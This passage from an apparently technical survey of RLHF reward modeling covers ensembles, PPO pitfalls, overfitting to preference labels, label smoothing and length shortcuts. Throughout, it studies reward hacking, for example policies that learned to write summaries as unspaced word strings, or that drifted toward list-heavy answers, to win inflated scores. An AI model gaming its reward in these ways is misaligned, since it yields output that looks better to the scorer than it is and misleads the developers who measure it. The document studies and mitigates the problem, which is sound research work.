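Here $\bar r$ is the mean score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median and a rule that subtracts the standard deviation, instead of the variance, from the mean.

Suppose five reward models score two answers to the wine question. They give the sensible answer 2.4, 2.2, 2.5, 2.3 and 2.1. They give a strange answer 8.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.4 and 0.9. The 8.0 comes from a flaw in the first model that the strange answer triggers.

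| Rule | Sensible answer | Strange answer |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| Mean | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Median | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Lowest score | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.3 | −1.3 |

Averaging the five scores reduces the flawed model's influence but still ranks the strange answer above the sensible one, while every other way of combining them ranks the sensible answer higher.

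The cautious rules work only if the models share a zero point. If one model scores everything three points lower than the others, its score will almost always be the lowest, and the ensemble will in effect be that single model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero. The correction is unnecessary when ranking answers by their mean score, because a constant shift affects every answer to a prompt equally.

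Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules from a single formula. For an ensemble, it becomes

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big) \approx \bar r - \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}(r),$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score. The approximation on the right is uncertainty-weighted scoring with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

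The approximation can be poor when one model's score is far from the others. With $\beta = 1$, the full formula scores the strange answer at 1.3, while the approximation scores it at −1.3, lower than any of the five models did. A single very high score has little effect on the full formula, but it increases the variance penalty in the approximation. At the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full formula's result is always within 0.08 points of the lowest of five scores, so a weak KL penalty calls for close to worst-case scoring.

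### How much ensembles help

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models, using a 7B "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labeled answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. The five models in each ensemble differed in the starting weights of their output layers and the order of their training data. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

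With 44M-parameter reward models and up to 12,500 answers generated per prompt, ensembles raised the gold score of the chosen answer by about 30% over a single reward model. The improvement was about 75% when some of the training labels were flipped. As the number of answers grew, the gold score never declined under worst-case or uncertainty-weighted scoring, but it did decline under mean scoring with flipped labels.

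The ensembles worked less well with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced the eventual decline in gold score but did not prevent it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the decline with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final score.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less favorable conclusion. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the answer chosen by an ensemble beat an ordinary answer from the fine-tuned policy. The figures below use the mean of five scores, with 64 answers per prompt for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness.

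| Reward model | TL;DR, 770M | TL;DR, 3B | Helpfulness, 770M | Helpfulness, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 79.2% | 85.3% | 75.9% | 77.9% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 81.4% | 87.3% | 77.6% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 85.0% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 81.6% |

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better in every column. The mean was usually the best scoring rule or close to it, unlike in Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels.

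Five of the table's 770M models have 3.9 billion parameters in total, slightly more than one 3B model, so the two can be compared at roughly equal size. With different pretraining seeds, the five did about as well as the single larger model on TL;DR (85.0% against 85.3%) and slightly better on Helpfulness (79.2% against 77.9%). With different fine-tuning seeds, they did worse on TL;DR and about the same on Helpfulness. Fine-tuning several copies of an existing model costs much less than pretraining a bigger one, which is why Coste and colleagues recommend ensembles. But these copies differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, and they help less than models pretrained separately. A developer who already has access to a larger pretrained model may do as well by using it.

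Ensembles of weak reward models also failed under heavy optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues ran PPO on TL;DR using the mean score of five separately pretrained 220M reward models. When they lowered the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, the larger reward model's score for the resulting summaries fell from −0.34 to −0.82. With 770M models, the same change raised the score from 1.85 to 2.04.

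Developers can also use disagreement between reward models to control how far the policy moves. Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of its scores, which penalizes the policy more for changing its behavior where the reward models disagree. In a simulation with three possible answers, ordinary optimization left the policy worse than its starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for their method. They then trained 80 policies with each method in several settings, and the variance-aware policies had more consistent rewards. However, a policy that moves less will tend to give more consistent results whether or not its answers improve. Their theory also assumes that errors on different answers are independent, so it doesn't cover a reward model that overrates every answer of a certain kind.

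### Mistakes that every member makes

An ensemble of reward models cannot average away an error that all its members share. In Eisenstein and colleagues' Helpfulness experiments, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and labelers chose them about as often as they rejected them. After PPO with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Three of the five members produced much the same result when used alone.

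Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the mathematics. Suppose each of $J$ reward models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between the errors of two models is $\rho$. The error in the mean score then has variance

$$\rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{J}.$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and five models cut the variance to a fifth of a single model's. If $\rho$ is 0.5, five models cut it only to 60%, the same as about 1.7 independent models. At that correlation, no number of models can reduce the variance more than two independent ones would.

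The benefit shrinks further when the policy searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab show that if a developer picks the highest-scoring of $K$ answers, the ensemble overrates the chosen answer by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the error in the mean score. The bound assumes that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$ and 16 answers, the limit is 2.35 points for one reward model, 1.05 for five models with independent errors, and 1.82 for five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

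Checking reward models for disagreement does not reveal an error they all share. Suppose all five models in an ensemble score lists two points too high. Their scores would be the same if lists really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the models' scores can distinguish these cases without further assumptions or an outside measure of quality. If the outside measure is a second model, it brings errors of its own, which look just like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two measures of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, so that the measures' errors are less likely to coincide.

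*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models' errors are unbiased, the quality of a policy trained on an ensemble of $n$ of them approaches the best achievable at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. This condition is demanding because ensemble members usually start from the same base model and can develop the same flawed preferences.

Using models from different families does not guarantee independent errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on grade-school math, using the average judgment of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the average judgment continued to rise. The four judges were prompted to evaluate answers, not trained on preference pairs, and one of them was the model being trained, so the result may not fully apply to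 ordinary reward models.

### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble takes less compute and memory if its members share most of their weights. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one 1.3B network three output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. Each extra output layer adds only a few thousand parameters. Judged by a 6.7B gold reward model, a policy trained on this model did about as well as one trained on three separate reward models, and both avoided the decline that followed ordinary PPO. The researchers trained the shared network for one epoch and each separate model for three.

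The comparison was with an ensemble whose members all came from the same pretrained model, the weaker type in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Output layers on one network share even more, so they are less likely to make different mistakes. Giving each member its own LoRA correction is a compromise. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a direct comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of output layers.

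WARM, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. The developer still has to train every reward model, but the result is a single model, so scoring during policy training takes no more compute than using one ordinary reward model. Averaging normally works only for networks that began from the same pretrained weights, because the weights of separately pretrained networks don't correspond. WARM therefore can't use the differences between pretraining seeds that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. The averaged model also produces only one score per answer, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

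*RewardUQ* (2026) compares two kinds of ensemble with two other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. One randomly switches off parts of a network several times and compares the resulting scores, and the other calculates a range of plausible weights for a single output layer. The comparison rewards methods for being confident when they are right and penalizes them for it when they are wrong. No method scored best on every dataset and model size. The output-layer method did best in most settings but did worse than an ensemble on one of the three training datasets.

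The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when that model was already a reward model trained on about 26 million preference pairs than when it was a general-purpose model. These tests measured only predictions on preference pairs, so they don't show which method would produce the best policy.

### When policy training fails

When PPO goes wrong, looking at the reward can help show whether the reward model gave bad scores or the algorithm made poor use of good ones. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1B runs moved unusually far from the reference policy, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and achieved higher rewards than the other runs even after the KL penalty. The policies had learned to write summaries as long strings of words without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred these summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

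PPO worked as intended in those runs, since it found text that the reward model scored highly. The 1B reward models were a likely weak point because they agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% for the 2.8B models and 77% for the 6.9B models. Making PPO more stable would not have fixed a reward model that favored text without spaces, although a stronger KL penalty might have kept the policy from finding such text.

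In 2023, DPO's developers ran the opposite test by giving PPO a correct reward. The policy had to write positive movie reviews, and a classifier supplied the true reward. PPO still achieved less reward than DPO for a given KL divergence. Errors in a learned reward model cannot explain that result, so the shortfall must have come from PPO or how the researchers set it up.

Their explanation concerns the variance of PPO's updates. An update that uses raw scores depends on the scores' overall level, even though that level doesn't affect which policy is best. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give answers A and B to the wine question, and one parameter controls how much it favors A. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to that parameter is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The update is the sampled answer's score multiplied by its derivative.

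| Scores of A and B | Amount subtracted | Update if the policy samples A | Update if it samples B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 and 1.4 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.7 | 0.25 |
| 102.4 and 101.4 | 0 | 51.2 | −50.7 | 0.25 |
| 2.4 and 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 102.4 and 101.4 | 101.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average is the same in every row, so the policy would learn the same thing from each if it had unlimited samples. With a limited number, the second row is almost all noise. Subtracting the expected score removes the noise without changing the average.

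DPO's developers derive the ideal amount to subtract from the RLHF objective. It is

$$\beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible answer. PPO's critic learns an estimate instead, and training can become unstable if the estimate is poor. Bradley–Terry reward models contribute to the difficulty because the zero point of their scores can differ from prompt to prompt. The remedy, however, is a better estimate of the expected score. GRPO and RLOO supply one without a critic, and they keep the reward model.

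### Details that decide whether PPO works

Some failures come from implementation details. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 in their own implementation, several of which can ruin a training run. One is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. PPO compares the probability of an answer under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that wrote it, and limits the update if the ratio moves too far from 1. With dropout on, the two probabilities differ even before any update. The KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason, so Huang and colleagues turned dropout off.

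A reward model's output is a valid score only at the token that marks the end of an answer, so if the policy reaches its length limit during PPO without producing that token, the last output is meaningless. Huang and colleagues found that their models' outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative. They gave unfinished answers a fixed score of −1, which also encouraged the policy to finish within the limit.

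A mistake earlier in training can make that problem common. Many programs pad short training examples with the end-of-answer token, then ignore every copy of that token when computing the loss, including the one that ends the answer. As a result, the policy never learns to end its answers. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their policies learned to stop.

They also followed OpenAI in how they initialized the critic and set the zero point of the reward scores. Dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation made summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. At equal length, policies trained with this step did about as well as those trained without it, so the step affected length more than quality.

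With these details in place, GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B policy's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The researchers got this result without searching for a learning rate. PPO therefore worked with a separately trained reward model, at least for summaries of up to 53 tokens.

### One score for a whole answer

Long answers are also difficult because a reward model gives one score to hundreds of tokens. If the policy answers the wine question with four good sentences and one false one, training on that score can discourage the good sentences or encourage the false one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that this mismatch between one score and many tokens is a structural cause of instability in RLHF, and that choosing settings carefully cannot remove it.

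Chen and colleagues warn that dividing the score directly among the tokens can worsen the problem, because people judge whole claims and sentences, and the score contains little reliable information about single words. Their method first divides the score among sentences. It replaces each sentence with alternatives and sets that sentence's share based on how much the reward model's score changes. A small network then divides each share among the sentence's tokens. The shares add up to the original score, and the reward model does not change.

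They tested the method with a 9B Gemma policy and a 2B reward model. Across three seeds, its training signals were the least volatile of the versions they compared. Dividing the score among tokens alone was more likely to cause problems early in training at high learning rates, and some token-level methods collapsed. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the full method's answers won about 53% of comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 36.5%.

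Because every version used the same reward model, the differences must have come from how the algorithm used the model's scores. The experiment is weaker evidence that a single score causes training to fail, because ordinary PPO did not collapse in the main runs and its policy stayed closest to the reference policy. The new method also calls the reward model many more times, since the model has to score an altered answer for each replacement sentence.

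## Overfitting to human preference labels

Changing how the algorithm uses a reward model's scores, as S2T-RLHF does, cannot correct what the model has learned from its labels. Overfitting worsens the model's predictions on held-out pairs. Developers measure those predictions by accuracy and log loss, and extra training can worsen one without changing the other.

### Accuracy and log loss

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the labeler chose. Log loss is the training loss averaged over the same pairs, and it also depends on how far apart the two scores are.

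Suppose a share $p$ of labelers, about 73%, prefer answer A to answer B on the wine stain question. If the reward model's margin in favor of A is $m$, its expected log loss on a new label is

$$p\,\log(1+e^{-m}) + (1-p)\,\log(1+e^{m}).$$

| Margin in favor of A | Predicted probability of A | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 27% | 1.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.69 |
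| 1 | 0.73 | 73% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 73% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 73% | 1.35 |

The expected loss is lowest at a margin of 1, where the predicted probability matches the share of labelers who prefer A. Raising the margin to 5 leaves accuracy at 73% but more than doubles the expected loss. The overconfident model then has a higher expected loss than a coin flip, and higher than a model that ranks B one point above A. If the pair's only training label favors A, the larger margin still lowers the training loss.

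The effect of an inflated margin depends on how developers use the scores. Picking the best of several answers depends only on their ranking, but policy training also depends on the size of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight of the KL penalty. If all the margins have grown by the same factor, developers can divide the scores by it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, rescaled their reward models' scores to minimize held-out loss. Rescaling cannot fix a model that is overconfident about only some pairs, such as those whose labels it has memorized. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends evaluating a reward model by its held-out accuracy, its calibration (whether its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice) and its effects in use.

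### The one-epoch rule and ranked answers

The common advice to train a reward model for only one epoch comes in large part from InstructGPT. When Ouyang and colleagues trained for longer, they saw overfitting because held-out loss got obviously worse, which can happen without any fall in accuracy.

They also found that a reward model could overfit within one epoch because of how they had collected the labels. At first, they shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, which scattered each ranking's pairs across the training run. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on it in up to eight separate updates during one epoch.

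The pairs in a ranking also repeat much of the same information. If a labeler ranks one answer first out of nine, that answer wins all eight of its comparisons. After a few updates, the reward model can recognize the answer and predict the labels for its remaining comparisons without having learned anything useful about other answers.

Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by keeping all the pairs for a prompt together. If a labeler ranked $K$ answers, the loss for that prompt is the average over its pairs:

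$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Each answer now contributes to one update per epoch, and a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four. The reward model stopped overfitting within the first epoch, and its accuracy and log loss on held-out data improved considerably.

Counting pairs can therefore make a dataset seem larger than it is. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties, but only 33,000 separate rankings.

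### How often labelers agree

No reward model can predict every label, because labelers disagree with each other. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3%. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite 73% agreement among researchers in OpenAI's earlier summarization project.

Agreement between labelers limits how accurate a reward model can be, although the limit isn't the agreement rate itself. If each labeler independently picks A with probability $p$, two labelers agree with probability

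$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If every pair is equally difficult, agreement of 72.6% implies that 84% of labelers prefer the more popular answer, so a perfect reward model would match 84% of labels. If instead some pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are coin flips, then 45% of pairs are obvious, and a perfect reward model would match only 72.6% of labels. Real datasets should fall between these extremes.

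A reward model that fits 95% of such labels in training has therefore memorized many choices that another labeler would have made differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats held-out accuracy of 68% to 75% as good and warns that higher figures often reflect quirks in the labels. That range is only a rough guide, since by the calculation above a model could reach up to 84% without fitting such quirks, and more on tasks where labelers agree more often.

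A reward model can also learn the tastes of particular labelers. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the held-out labelers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. The difference is small, but it would not have appeared if the same people had labeled both the training and test sets.

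### A single comparison can mislead the reward model

Disagreement does the most damage when there are few labels to average. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates this with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, option 1 beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset has a thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2 but only one of options 1 and 3.

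In a thousand labeled comparisons, option 1 should beat option 2 about 731 times. The score difference that best fits those results is $\log(731/269)$, or 1.0, which matches the true difference. Chance typically shifts this estimate by only about 0.07.

Only one label compares options 1 and 3. If option 1 won, increasing $r_1 - r_3$ always lowers the loss, so the best fit is $r_1 - r_3 = +\infty$. If option 3 won, the best fit is $r_1 - r_3 = -\infty$.

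Option 3 wins with a probability of 27%. If it does, the fitted reward model ranks it infinitely far above option 1, and a policy trained without a KL penalty will always choose it, for a true reward of 0 instead of 1. If option 1 wins, the order is correct, but the model still overfits because it predicts that option 3 can never win, although option 3 will win 27% of future comparisons. The expected held-out loss is infinite in both cases.

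A larger dataset doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-option problem in which the best fit has at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large held-out loss. In their proof, the comparison between options 1 and 3 becomes rarer as the dataset grows, so it always has a good chance of appearing exactly once. If the share of each comparison stays fixed, the estimated scores converge to the true ones as the dataset grows.

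Stopping early helps because the scores take time to move toward infinity. If all three scores start equal, one step of gradient descent over the whole dataset changes each score in proportion to the option's wins minus its losses. The table shows the unlucky case, in which option 3 won its only comparison.

| Option | True score | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
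| 1 | 1 | 731 | 270 | 461 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 269 | 731 | −462 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +∞ |

After one step, option 1 is well ahead, and the misleading label has barely affected option 3. With enough further training, option 3 would overtake option 1.

But a single training step also favors options that appear often. An option that wins 60 of 100 comparisons gains 20 units, while one that wins all 10 of its comparisons gains only 10. Stopping early therefore protects against rare misleading labels by leaving the model undertrained.

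In real preference data, most answers appear in only a few pairs, so the same two answers are never compared anything close to a thousand times. The example applies more naturally to features of answers. Labelers may prefer usable instructions across thousands of pairs, while a particular phrase about club soda appears in only one. A network is likely to learn the common pattern first and later use the rare phrase to fit labels that the pattern doesn't explain.

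### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to keep training but change the labels along the way. Each label starts at 1 for the answer the labeler chose. In every epoch, their method first trains the reward model on the current labels. It then computes the model's predicted probability that a labeler would choose that answer and moves the label part of the way toward the prediction:

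$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,y_{\text{old}} + \gamma\,\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

$\gamma$ sets how far the label moves, and it was 0.7 in the language-model experiments. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch. The label becomes $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$. The margin that best fits this label is $\log(0.72/0.28)$, or about 0.94, and widening the margin further would increase the loss. If the probability had been only 0.2, the label would have become 0.44, which slightly favors the other answer.

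In the three-option example, the thousand comparisons of options 1 and 2 change their scores quickly. With suitable settings, the model learns the correct difference between those scores before the labels have changed much. The single comparison of options 1 and 3 has little effect on the scores, so its label drifts toward 0.5 before they change much. The model then gives options 1 and 3 roughly equal scores instead of scores infinitely far apart.

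The method still requires stopping training early. Zhu and colleagues prove that if training runs to convergence, every option ends up with the same score. They also designed a version without this flaw, but it performed worse in preliminary experiments and still overfit. In their main experiments with language models, they ended each epoch by reverting to the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss.

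They compared smoothing with ordinary training for reward models of 125M, 1B and 3B parameters, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by a 6B reward model's scores. The reward models began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with smoothing, held-out loss kept falling until training converged.

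The researchers then used the best checkpoint from each method to train a 125M-parameter policy with PPO. The policy trained against the ordinary reward model eventually lost true reward, while the one trained against the smoothed model kept improving. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, extra epochs of ordinary training reduced accuracy much less, but smoothing still led to a noticeably better policy. Because both methods used their best checkpoints, these results show that early stopping alone did not capture all the benefit of smoothing.

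These experiments suited the method because the labels contained the random variation that the theory assumes. But human errors can be systematic. If most labelers prefer a confident but false answer, the reward model will learn to score it higher, and smoothing will move the few correct labels toward the majority's mistake. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the labels, as well as random variation, may contribute to overfitting.

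### When extra epochs do little harm

Other experiments found less damage from repeated training. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7B Llama reward models for five epochs on three datasets, and held-out accuracy did not fall significantly, even after the fifth epoch. WebGPT has about 20,000 human comparisons of answers to questions, Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by votes, and RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, in which a language model wrote one reply to be better and the other to be worse.

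This result is compatible with Ouyang and colleagues' warning, because Singhal and colleagues tracked accuracy, not the log loss that Ouyang and colleagues described. For policy training, Singhal and colleagues also used reward models trained for only one or two epochs, stopping once held-out accuracy no longer improved, so they didn't test whether five epochs would have led to a worse policy.

Their five-epoch runs suggest that reward models don't always memorize their data. For most training pairs, the average margin across the later epochs stayed close to zero. A model that had memorized those labels would have had large positive margins. The few pairs with large margins tended to follow a simple pattern in which the longer answer was preferred.

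Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models trained on small datasets did poorly because they had received too few updates. To test this, they trained some models for four epochs on 2,000 pairs and others for one epoch on 8,000 pairs, so that both groups processed the same number of examples.

| Different pairs | Epochs | Examples processed | Held-out log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.686 |
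| 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 0.655 |

A model that always predicts a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. Three extra epochs of training reduced the reward model's loss by 0.002, while 6,000 new pairs reduced it by 0.031. When the researchers used the reward models to choose among answers, the extra epochs made no difference to the gold model's scores for the chosen answers, but the extra data raised them substantially.

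This is a weak test of overfitting. All the losses were close to chance, so the models had learned little that further training could degrade. The gold model also always chose the answer it scored higher, so the data contained no random labels to memorize. Human labels would have given the reward models more opportunity to overfit.

A model can become more useful even as its held-out loss rises. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's supervised model for 16 epochs, although its held-out loss worsened after one, because its answers kept improving according to both the reward model and human raters. The supervised model wrote answers instead of scoring them, so the result may not apply to reward models, but it shows why developers should test a model on the task they need it for.

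### Does the one-epoch rule still hold?

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) questioned the one-epoch rule in *RewardBench 2*. They trained reward models from several starting models on two preference datasets, separately and combined, and varied the learning rate and number of epochs. Their benchmark mainly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four. For eight of the 18 combinations of starting model and data, the best run lasted two epochs.

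The comparison is weaker evidence for two epochs than it may seem. The researchers chose the runs by their scores on the same benchmark, so some may have scored well by luck. The benchmark also depends mostly on the order of the reward model's scores, so it would miss much of the harm from inflated margins between them.

Malik and colleagues also trained an 8B policy with PPO using 17 different reward models. Several of the effective ones had been trained for more than one epoch. But most reasonably good reward models produced similar policies, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, so this test could easily have missed a small amount of overfitting. Policy performance suffered far more when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

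*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on one of its language models, describes reward models that memorized their data and suffered a "catastrophic collapse" in performance during a second epoch. Cohere's researchers responded by training in two stages on different data.

The first stage was one epoch over about 4 million lower-quality examples that an ensemble of reward models had relabeled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality examples, smaller batches, and a maximum learning rate less than a tenth of the first stage's. The finished reward model scored 92.7% on the original RewardBench.

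It's unclear from the two findings exactly when a second epoch becomes harmful, because the teams used different data and settings. A developer with millions of examples also has less reason to repeat any of them. Two reward models mentioned earlier started from models trained on 15 million and about 26 million preference pairs, far more than InstructGPT had. If Gao and colleagues' result holds at that scale, training on an unused pair helps more than repeating an old one.

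Current practice remains close to the original rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends training for only one epoch. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used two epochs for 2B models trained with LoRA and one epoch for an 8B model with all weights trainable. LoRA may make a second epoch safer because it trains fewer weights, which limits the model's capacity to memorize labels, though the two setups also differed in other ways.

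One epoch is therefore still a sensible default, particularly when developers train all of a model's weights on noisy human labels. Two epochs sometimes work better, and the evidence doesn't support a fixed limit. With little extra compute, developers can measure accuracy and log loss on held-out pairs during training and keep the best checkpoint. The held-out pairs should come from different prompts than the training pairs, and preferably from different users, as they did for InstructGPT. Otherwise, a model that has memorized particular answers may seem able to judge new ones.

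### Random errors and systematic ones

Reward models can still learn from data with many wrong labels if the errors are random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences, which record how much better one answer is than another, and deliberately corrupted the labels. After five epochs, a model with clean labels averaged 84.3% on RewardBench. A model with half its labels randomized still reached 75.7%, and one with entirely random labels scored 53.2%, close to chance. When labels were shifted instead of randomized, the average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%.

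Random labeling errors weaken a preference without reversing it. If half the labels in a preference dataset are assigned at random, about a quarter of all labels are wrong. An answer that 73% of people prefer will then win about 62% of the recorded comparisons. With enough data, the reward model still learns to prefer that answer, but the best-fitting reward margin falls from 1 to 0.47, so the errors harm calibration more than accuracy.

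The experiment did not compare five epochs with one, so it shows tolerance of noise but not whether fewer epochs would have worked better. It may also understate the harm from real labeling errors, which are not spread evenly across the data. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), labelers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and reward models tend to memorize the resulting errors. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) adds that differences in expertise can introduce errors on tasks that require specialist knowledge. If most labelers misjudge the same kind of medical answer, collecting more of their labels will make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

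### Filtering and softening the labels

Many developers try to remove unreliable labels before training. Some evidence suggests that clear preferences are more useful than ambiguous ones. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), reward models trained on clear and consistent preferences learned faster and generalized better than those trained on ambiguous or unreliable ones. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simulation with a small network in which between 10% and 80% of the comparisons were ambiguous, meaning that each answer had a 40% to 60% chance of winning. Choices based on the learned rewards got worse as the share of ambiguous comparisons increased.

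Neither result means that discarding ambiguous pairs will help. The simulation replaced clear comparisons with ambiguous ones, whereas filtering a dataset leaves fewer pairs. In OpenAI's summarization project, attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still better than nothing, and removing labels from people who often disagreed with the researchers did not help.

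Filtering can also distort the preferences that remain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends collecting three labels per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is 67%, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. If each labeler has a 73% chance of choosing A, all three choose A with probability $0.73^3$, or about 0.39, and all three choose B with probability $0.27^3$, or about 0.02. A therefore wins in about 95% of such pairs that survive the filter.

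A reward model that fits the filtered labels perfectly would learn a margin of 3 instead of 1. It would rank the answers correctly but greatly overestimate how many people agree with that ranking. Its log loss on new, unfiltered labels would be 0.86, compared with 0.58 for a model trained on all the labels, even though neither had memorized anything.

Training on the share of votes avoids this distortion. If two of three labelers choose A, the label is 0.67. Across many pairs like this one, the labels average 0.73, so the best-fitting margin remains 1. But collecting three votes triples the labeling work for each pair, so OpenAI's summarization team usually collected one label per pair and used the time to cover more pairs. When the team combined three labels by majority vote, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

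Cohere also used soft labels, which fall between 0 and 1. Some reflected how strongly people preferred an answer, and others came from ensembles of models. The company labeled its most trusted examples 0.999 instead of 1, and trusted ties 0.5. A label of 0.999 still allows high confidence, but it sets a finite target of about 6.9 for the margin. A label of 0.5 teaches the model to score two equally good answers the same, whereas an ordinary preference label would teach it to favor one.

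## Reward models that learn length, style and other shortcuts

A reward model can be trained on accurate labels and still not learn why people chose one answer over another. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, the model can predict many of the labels from length alone. Developers usually split one dataset into training and test pairs, so the chosen answers tend to be longer in both, and the model will do about as well on the test pairs.

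Suppose the policy gives a new answer to the wine question: "Red wine stains are a common problem, but the right approach can make your shirt look as good as new. Rub the stain firmly with hot water, then put the shirt in a hot dryer until the stain is gone." This answer is three times as long as "Blot the stain, cover it with salt, then rinse it in cold water," but it is worse, because heat sets the stain. A reward model that had learned to score answers by length would rate the longer one higher.

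Learning a shortcut differs from memorizing labels. The table compares two extreme reward models on a dataset in which labelers chose the longer answer 70% of the time.

| Reward model | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs where the longer answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes every label and learns nothing else | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Scores answers by length alone | 70% | 70% | 0% |

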